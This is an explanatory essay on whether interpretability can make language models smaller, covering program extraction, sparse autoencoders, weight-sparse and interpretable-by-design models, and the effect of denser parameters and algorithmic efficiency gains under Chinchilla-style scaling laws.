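MIPS solved 32 of 62 such tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write the code from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The benchmark included only tasks that the small networks had learned perfectly. The researchers had also searched for the smallest network that could do each task, so MIPS shortened computations that ordinary methods had already made small.

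MIPS finds out which cluster stands for which bits by trying every assignment, so the computation it needs grows quickly with the number of bits. Two bits give four clusters and 24 possible assignments, three bits give 40,320 assignments, and four bits give about 21 trillion. A language model's hidden state contains far more than four bits, and nobody expects it to fall into a few neat clusters.

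### Programs from transformers

Later work applies the idea to transformers, the kind of network that language models use. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small GPT-2-style models into a programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. One operation selects earlier positions to read from, another averages their contents, and a third transforms each position separately.

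The translation is exact if the step that rescales the model's vectors can be treated as linear. But the resulting program starts out enormous, because it keeps a separate variable for every path information can take through the model. It begins with one variable for the tokens and one for their positions. Each head in a layer then makes a new version of every existing variable, and the feed-forward part adds one more. With 12 heads, there are 2 + 24 + 1 = 27 variables after the first layer and 352 after the second. After 12 layers, the size of the smallest GPT-2, there would be about 49 trillion.

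Huang and colleagues avoid writing out the full program by pruning it as they go, and accept the result if it matches the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. This often produced short, readable programs for tasks such as copying a sequence, finding the most common symbol or matching brackets. The method worked on models that could also handle longer inputs than they had trained on but failed on the others, perhaps because those models had learned many special cases for which no short program exists. *Weights to Code*, another 2026 paper, extracts readable programs from a design called the Discrete Transformer.

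Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used real language models but rewrote only their attention patterns. An attention head's pattern sets how much information each token takes from each earlier one. For every head in GPT-2, TinyLlama 1.1B, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and the older model BERT, they had Claude Sonnet 4 write a Python program that predicts this pattern from the text alone. All 1,664 programs cost about $150 in total. The researchers then replaced the heads' patterns with the programs' output, starting with the best matches.

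Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity by 16% in the best case, which is about 0.15 nats of extra loss. Scores on multiple-choice tests hardly fell until 30 to 40% of the heads had been replaced. But many of the matches are not very informative about the particular head. For 96% of the heads in GPT-2, a program written for another head matched better than the head's own program, and many of the best-matching programs simply attend to the first token. Hayes and colleagues also tried deleting heads instead of replacing them. Deletion did more harm than replacement in GPT-2 and the 3-billion-parameter model, but in TinyLlama the two did equally well up to about a quarter of the heads.

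The saving is also small. A program replaces only the weights that determine which tokens a head attends to, and the head still needs the weights that process information from those tokens. In GPT-2, replacing a quarter of the heads would remove about 4% of the parameters in the layers and none of the neurons. Deleting those heads entirely would remove twice as many parameters. Running 36 Python programs for every text would probably also take more computation than using the weights they replace.

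### Understanding usually adds units

The main objection to the reply is that interpretability tools tend to make a model larger. Sparse autoencoders are the clearest example. They take a vector $x$ from inside a model and compute

$$f = \max(0,\; W_{\text{in}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{out}}\,f + c$$

The list of features $f$ is much longer than $x$, but training keeps almost all of its entries at zero for any given token while making the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the direction that the model seems to use for one feature, and researchers can name the feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

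The example of three features in two dimensions shows why the list has to be longer. With the directions 120 degrees apart, the model stores the first feature as (1, 0), the second as (−0.5, 0.87) and the third as (−0.5, −0.87). Neither number has a simple meaning, because each changes with more than one feature. An autoencoder with three units could rewrite (−0.5, 0.87) as (0, 1, 0), where each number stands for one feature, but this takes three numbers instead of two.

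Autoencoders need many more parameters in real models. The ones that Arora and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B have 32,768 features for a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each has about 268 million parameters, so covering a single location in each of the 32 layers takes 8.6 billion, more than the model itself has.

Even so, autoencoders reconstruct a model's activity imperfectly. OpenAI reported in 2024 that when it replaced part of GPT-4's activity with the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. Under the original Chinchilla exponents, that makes the reducible loss about 1.4 times as large. Researchers often add back what the autoencoder misses as an error term, which restores the performance but leaves part of the computation unexplained.

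The finished product doesn't have to run the autoencoder, and some analyses, such as Arora and colleagues' grammar circuits, don't need one. But a developer would still have to convert whatever they find in the readable version back into a compact form.

Compactness and interpretability conflict at that last step, because sharing neurons makes a model smaller but harder to interpret. A developer can still use an explanation to find features that nobody needs, or several that do the same job, but each successful round of compression would make the network harder to analyse in the next.

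### More neurons with fewer connections

The extra neurons don't have to add parameters. If each neuron has only a few connections, a network can have many more neurons with the same number of nonzero weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained such networks on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

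The number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width, so a model in which only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero has to be about 32 times as wide as a dense model with the same number of nonzero weights, and has about 32 times as many neurons. A neuron in a model with a width of 2,048 could have 4,096 connections, but at this sparsity it would have about four on average.

These networks are much easier to understand. One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first layer responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense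 model with the same loss.

The explanations were also good enough to predict failures. One model tracked how deeply a list was nested by averaging over the open brackets in the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average, and the model did close long nested lists wrongly. Dense models of similar ability, which the researchers had never analysed, made the same mistake. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers have explanations of their own, which isn't the case in dense models.

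Gao and colleagues describe their models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and don't expect them ever to be as capable as the best models. Training still has to compute an update for every weight, including the 999 in 1,000 that end up as zero. Among models of the same total size, sparser ones had higher loss. Adding neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both loss and interpretability. The researchers struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has tens of thousands of times as many.

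One proposal for existing dense models is to train a sparse model alongside the dense one, with translators between the two at every layer. The first results are preliminary. If the method works, the sparse model could explain the dense one, but it would be an additional network rather than a smaller replacement.

### Cheaper ways to make a model readable

Other approaches need much less compute, mainly because they simplify only part of the model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, further train a finished model with a penalty on every attention link between tokens. The penalty automatically gets stronger while the loss is below a chosen limit and weaker when the loss goes above it.

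Only 0.22% of the links remained in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. A GPT-2 head that reads 64 tokens has 2,080 possible links, and on average fewer than ten were left. When GPT-2 had to copy a letter from earlier in a sequence, 9 attention heads explained its behaviour, down from 61.

Draye and colleagues say that the models kept their original loss, but they set the loss limits slightly higher, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo. By Kaplan's formula, OLMo's loss would rise by about the same 0.04 nats if it had a fifth fewer parameters. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the same rise corresponds to 44% fewer parameters. These conversions are rough, since the formulas come from other models and texts. OLMo's benchmark scores stayed largely the same.

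The method doesn't remove any weights or neurons either. It shows that most links between tokens are unnecessary, which could save computing if chips could skip them. But the model still takes up as much memory as before, because the links aren't stored numbers.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs (2026), describes a model with the explanation built in from the start. The company trained this model, Steerling-8B, on text labelled with over 33,000 concepts. Between the last layer and the output, a module rewrites the token's vector as a sum of contributions from concepts, so the score of every possible next token is also a sum. If the model suggests "insulin", a user can see how much of that word's score came from a concept such as diabetes, and can turn that concept up or down.

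The module makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and Madsen and colleagues expect it to fall below 1% in the largest models, because the list of concepts stays the same while the rest of the model grows. They trained smaller models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of compute, and conclude that it imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models scale.

The evidence for a fixed penalty is less clear than Madsen and colleagues suggest. In ordinary next-token models, the loss fell with compute at an exponent of 0.060 without the module and 0.070 with it. If those exponents held, the interpretable models would catch up as they grow. But Madsen and colleagues think the steeper slope is partly an artefact, because the concept list takes up too large a share of the parameters in the smallest models and makes them look especially bad. When they used the small models to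 predict Steerling-8B's loss, they got 2.61, but the actual loss was 2.72.

Steerling-8B's average benchmark score came within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This is the company's own evaluation, and it compares Steerling with other developers' models instead of an otherwise identical model without the module. Those models had different data and designs, so it's hard to say how much of the gap is due to interpretability.

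The module's position is more relevant to the number of neurons. It comes after the last layer, so it shows which concepts affect the output but not how the neurons compute them. The model has as many neurons as before, and someone who wanted to remove some would still not know which ones to remove.

### Has understanding beaten ordinary compression?

None of these studies used an understanding of a model's parts to produce a smaller general-purpose model that does better than ordinary compression. The pruned Python models come closest, but they are specialized, and random pruning worked about as well.

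That comparison with random pruning also suggests how a researcher could show convincingly that interpretability helps. They would compress the same model to the same size twice, once with interpretability and once without, and then give both versions the same further training. Without the further training, the version made with interpretability might look better only because the other hasn't had time to recover. The tests should include long tasks and obscure facts as well as perplexity.

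Understanding a model could also shrink it only so far, because unrelated facts have no shorter form. If 60% of a model's neurons hold such facts, already packed about as tightly as training allows, then even eliminating all the others would remove only 40% of the neurons, which is within the range that structured pruning already reaches before performance collapses. If facts take up only 5%, eliminating the rest would shrink the model twentyfold. Nobody has measured this share in a large language model, and it may not be well defined, since the same neuron can hold facts and take part in reasoning.

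## Would denser models weaken or strengthen the case for scaling?

Suppose that researchers found a way to make each parameter do the work of ten. Interpretability might lead them there, although it hasn't so far, or they might simply find a better way to train. More generally, if each parameter does the work of $k$, the Chinchilla formula for the loss becomes

$$L = E + \frac{A}{(kN)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

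With the original exponent of 0.34, a tenfold gain multiplies the size-dependent term by $10^{-0.34}$, or 0.46. For Chinchilla, that term would fall from 0.084 to 0.038 nats. The data term would stay at 0.163, so the total reducible loss would fall by only 18%.

Making the model ten times larger would then multiply the size-dependent term by 0.46 again, just as it would have done without the denser packing:

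| Parameters | Size-dependent loss today | With ten times the work per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 0.084 | 0.038 |
| 700 billion | 0.038 | 0.017 |
| 7 trillion | 0.017 | 0.008 |

On a graph with logarithmic axes, denser packing moves the line to the left by a factor of ten but doesn't change its slope.

Greater density could make extra parameters more or less valuable, depending on whether the developer keeps the model's size or shrinks it to keep the same loss. At 70 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size removes 0.045 nats of loss today but would remove only 0.021 from the denser model, which has less loss left to remove. Each parameter added at that size would therefore remove less than half as much loss as it does now. But the denser model would need only 7 billion parameters to match the old loss, and each parameter added at that smaller size would remove ten times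 as much loss as one added to Chinchilla today.

### A lower curve or a steeper one

A higher exponent would instead make $k$ grow with model size, so large developers would benefit most. Suppose a new design had an exponent of 0.40 instead of 0.34, and both designs had the same size-dependent loss at 1 billion parameters. A new model with 10 billion parameters would match an old one with 15 billion, and a new model with 1 trillion would match an old one with 3.4 trillion.

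Returns would still diminish. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a study of how developers with small budgets catch up, a steeper curve multiplies the compute of large training runs by a larger factor but doesn't change the long-run results.

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that algorithmic progress has lowered only the constant factor in the compute needed for a given performance. He cites Epoch AI's estimate that better algorithms divide this compute by about 3 each year. An improvement that took exponentially more compute before still does a year later, he says, but the constant is a third as large. He thinks someone may still discover a learning method with much stronger returns to scale, since people become intelligent without reading the whole internet.

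### Do efficiency gains grow with scale?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training three kinds of network on the same web text. (Gundlach also led the study of small budgets catching up.) One was an LSTM, a design from before transformers that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The others were a transformer with early components and one with modern components. The largest had 29 million parameters. The researchers subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest, which implies the following:

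| Design | Scaling exponent for compute | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 31,000 times |
| Early transformer | 0.089 | 2,400 times |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 1,700 times |

These factors are far larger than the 91 from the original Chinchilla fit. That fit used different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens, so comparisons within the table are safer.

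The switch from LSTMs to transformers made the curve steeper, so Ord's claim is wrong about that change. The modern transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and a twenty-ninth to reach 2.5. But his claim fits the later changes well, since they barely affected the exponent. The steeper curve also counts against the simplest form of the quanta hypothesis, in which the exponent depends only on how often the text requires each skill, because all three designs were trained on the same text.

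Gains from separate improvements also overlapped. If they multiplied, the modern transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than the LSTM at small scale, but the measured reduction was 7.9 times.

A gain can grow with scale even if the exponent stays the same. Kaplan's team had advised developers to put most of a larger budget into model size, and the Chinchilla team advised them to increase size and data equally. The two recommendations move further apart as budgets grow, so switching to the better one saves more on large runs. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all these savings to the training budgets of 2023:

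- 352 times from replacing LSTMs with transformers
- 3.7 times from dividing compute between size and data as the Chinchilla team recommended
- 2.6 times from everything else they included

Together, these multiply to about 3,360 times, and the first two account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. At small budgets, the total might be only 20 times.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho objects that the experiments were tiny and that the conclusions extrapolate over five orders of magnitude in compute. The estimate is indeed sensitive to such extrapolation. If the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total efficiency gain could range from 485 to about 36,000 times. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers, and similar effort might have improved the LSTM's exponent. The experiments show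 more convincingly that efficiency gains can grow with scale than how large those gains have become.

Mixtures of experts may be another example, and they account for most of the recent growth in neuron counts. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that this design reduces the compute needed by a constant factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that disagree about the size of the saving but both suggest that it grows with training compute. One puts it at 7 times for a run of $10^{22}$ operations, and the other at 20 times for a run of $10^{20}$. Filtering the training text may instead help small runs but not very large ones.

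*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were looking for them. A company that expects to have four times as much compute next year has little reason to perfect a method for small models. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to denser packing and make faster progress on it than they have in the past.

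### How fast is efficiency improving?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less training compute a model needs each year to reach the same performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early estimate for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models with public designs and datasets from different years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead compared existing models that reached similar capabilities with different amounts of compute.

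| Source | What the estimate covers | Yearly reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Patel and Han | Small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models at the budgets of leading developers, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Direct comparisons of existing models | 2 to 400 times, median 10 |
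| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess for all of training | 10 times (80% interval 2 to 50) |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. Ho's includes the later stages of training, for example, while Patel and Han studied only the initial training on text. Comparing existing models is also very noisy. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a monthly trend would mean that efficiency improves by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, each year.

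Even a tenfold gain a year is hard to reconcile with how little the designs have changed. Ho points out that this rate implies a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. He attributes much of the measured progress to better training data, and some to improvements that save more compute as training runs grow. In Patel and Han's experiment, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 over the whole period, compared with 3.7 for better models. They warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have more spare capacity.

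None of these numbers directly measures how densely models pack information, because a model can also save training compute by needing less text instead of fewer parameters. Ho and his coauthors tried to separate the two effects and found that most of the gain came from needing less text. But Ho calls this weak evidence, since small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

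### Repeated doublings

A single gain in density shifts the curve once, and the next improvement in loss again takes a large multiple of the resources. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) works out the consequences over time by separating the computing that a scaling law requires from the energy a developer uses to supply it. Better chips, shorter number formats, sparse designs and faster software all provide more computing per unit of energy.

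Suppose a developer uses the same amount of energy every year and efficiency doubles $b$ times a year. If the developer starts with one year's worth of compute and keeps adding to it, the share of the reducible loss that remains after $t$ years is

$$X(t) = \left(1 + \frac{2^{bt} - 1}{b \ln 2}\right)^{-\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the scaling exponent for compute. The expression in brackets is the total compute so far, measured in multiples of the first year's. Lu uses an exponent of 0.063, and the original Chinchilla fit implies 0.154. After ten years, the formula gives:

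| Efficiency | Reducible loss left, exponent 0.063 | Reducible loss left, exponent 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 86% | 69% |
| Doubles every 2 years | 75% | 50% |
| Doubles every 16 months | 69% | 41% |

If a model could perform as well with a tenth of the parameters, and this cut its training compute tenfold, the gain would equal 3.3 doublings of training efficiency. At one doubling every 16 months, that is about four and a half years of progress, after which the developer would need another source of gains.

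Lu's word "requires" is too strong. Developers can also raise their budgets, and Lu accepts that larger clusters and more power can provide some of the progress. Repeated efficiency doublings become necessary only once developers can no longer afford to keep raising their spending. The paper contains no new measurements, so it shows what steady progress would require but not whether efficiency will keep doubling.

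### Learning may take more neurons than running

Training and running a model can become more efficient at different rates. Lu cites a 280-fold fall in the cost of running a model with GPT-3.5's performance between late 2022 and late 2024, a much faster fall than any of the central estimates for training. A model that needed only a tenth as many parameters from the start of training would be cheaper to both train and run, but if a developer could only shrink the finished model, training would cost as much as before.

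An early result suggested that most of a large network might be unnecessary, even for training. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Frankle and Carbin trained small image-recognition networks, removed the smallest weights, and reset the rest to their starting values. After retraining, networks with 10 to 20% of the original weights, and sometimes fewer, did as well as the full network. They did worse when retrained from new random values. Frankle and Carbin concluded that a large network contains a few small ones that happen to start with favourable values, like winning tickets in a lottery.

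But they had to train the full network first to find out which weights to keep. Frankle and others later found that in larger networks, resetting the weights to their original values no longer worked. They had to use values from a little way into training instead, so the full network had to do at least the first part of the learning.

*Train Large, Then Compress* (Li, Wallace and colleagues, 2020) turned this into practical advice, which was to train very large models and stop early. Larger transformers learned so much more from each training step that they often reached a given performance with less total compute, even though each step took more. They also tolerated compression better, so a heavily compressed large model did better than a lightly compressed small one. The Chinchilla results later favoured smaller models, but they don't undermine the narrower point that a model may need more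 neurons to learn something than to use it afterwards. The pruned Python models of Michaud and colleagues also fit this point, since they did better than models of the same size trained from scratch.

Distillation similarly depends on compute that is easy to overlook. According to Epoch AI, the small model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and only 3% of the training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Ho notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities but doesn't let a developer reach higher ones with the compute of the largest run so far.

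### Would understanding a model make training cheaper?

Developers could also save compute by using interpretability to learn what to build in from the start. In the most optimistic case, a full understanding of GPT-4 would reveal that it consists of a model of the world, a planner and something that sets its goals. They could then build these parts separately and scale up only the model of the world.

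One reason for doubt is that the same effort would probably save far more compute if it went into ordinary research on training. Another is that the two kinds of research address different questions. A researcher has to know what a model has learned to explain how it handles an unfamiliar problem, but a developer who wants to train a model with less compute has to know what makes learning fast, and a complete description of the finished network might not reveal that.

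The evidence so far supports the doubters. The two largest gains in Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown came from a new architecture and from fitting curves to the losses of many models, and neither required anyone to explain what a trained model's neurons do. But nobody has fully understood a large language model, so the optimistic case remains untested. Researchers could test it fairly by designing a network around parts identified in an existing model, then checking whether it learns more than a conventional network trained with the same compute.

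### Smaller models or better ones?

If each parameter were ten times as effective, developers could build smaller models. A model with 7 billion parameters could match Chinchilla after training on the same text, and it would cost a tenth as much to train and run. Developers could instead spend the same amount to build a more capable model.

The Chinchilla formula suggests that, with the tenfold gain in density, the most capable model a developer could train on a fixed budget would also be smaller. The gain is equivalent to having ten times the compute, which removes about 30% of the reducible loss. The best way to use it is to cut the parameter count to about 28% of the original number and train on 3.5 times as much text. If the developer couldn't find the extra text, denser packing could reduce only the part of the loss that depends on model size.

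Developers already make models smaller than the optimum from this calculation. Patel and Han say that leading models train on up to 100 times as much text as would be optimal for training compute alone, because smaller models are cheaper to run. But the largest models have also grown since GPT-4o, as Erdil predicted. DeepSeek released V4-Flash for cheap use and V4-Pro for harder tasks together, so developers will probably put some savings into cheaper models and some into more capable ones.

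Smaller models may not reduce the total amount of computing. If each answer takes a tenth as much computing, and the lower price leads people to ask for twenty times as many, developers need twice as much computing overall. That could strengthen the case for building data centres even as the case for adding neurons to each model weakens.

Developers could also use the savings to run more copies of their models to do AI research, which might lead to further savings. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, this loop would speed up progress without any growth in human labour or computing power only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the gain since early 2025 has been about 9% per point, based on reports from Anthropic staff that Claude made them four times as productive. The fourfold figure is probably too high,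 so the true gain may be lower, but Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been rising.
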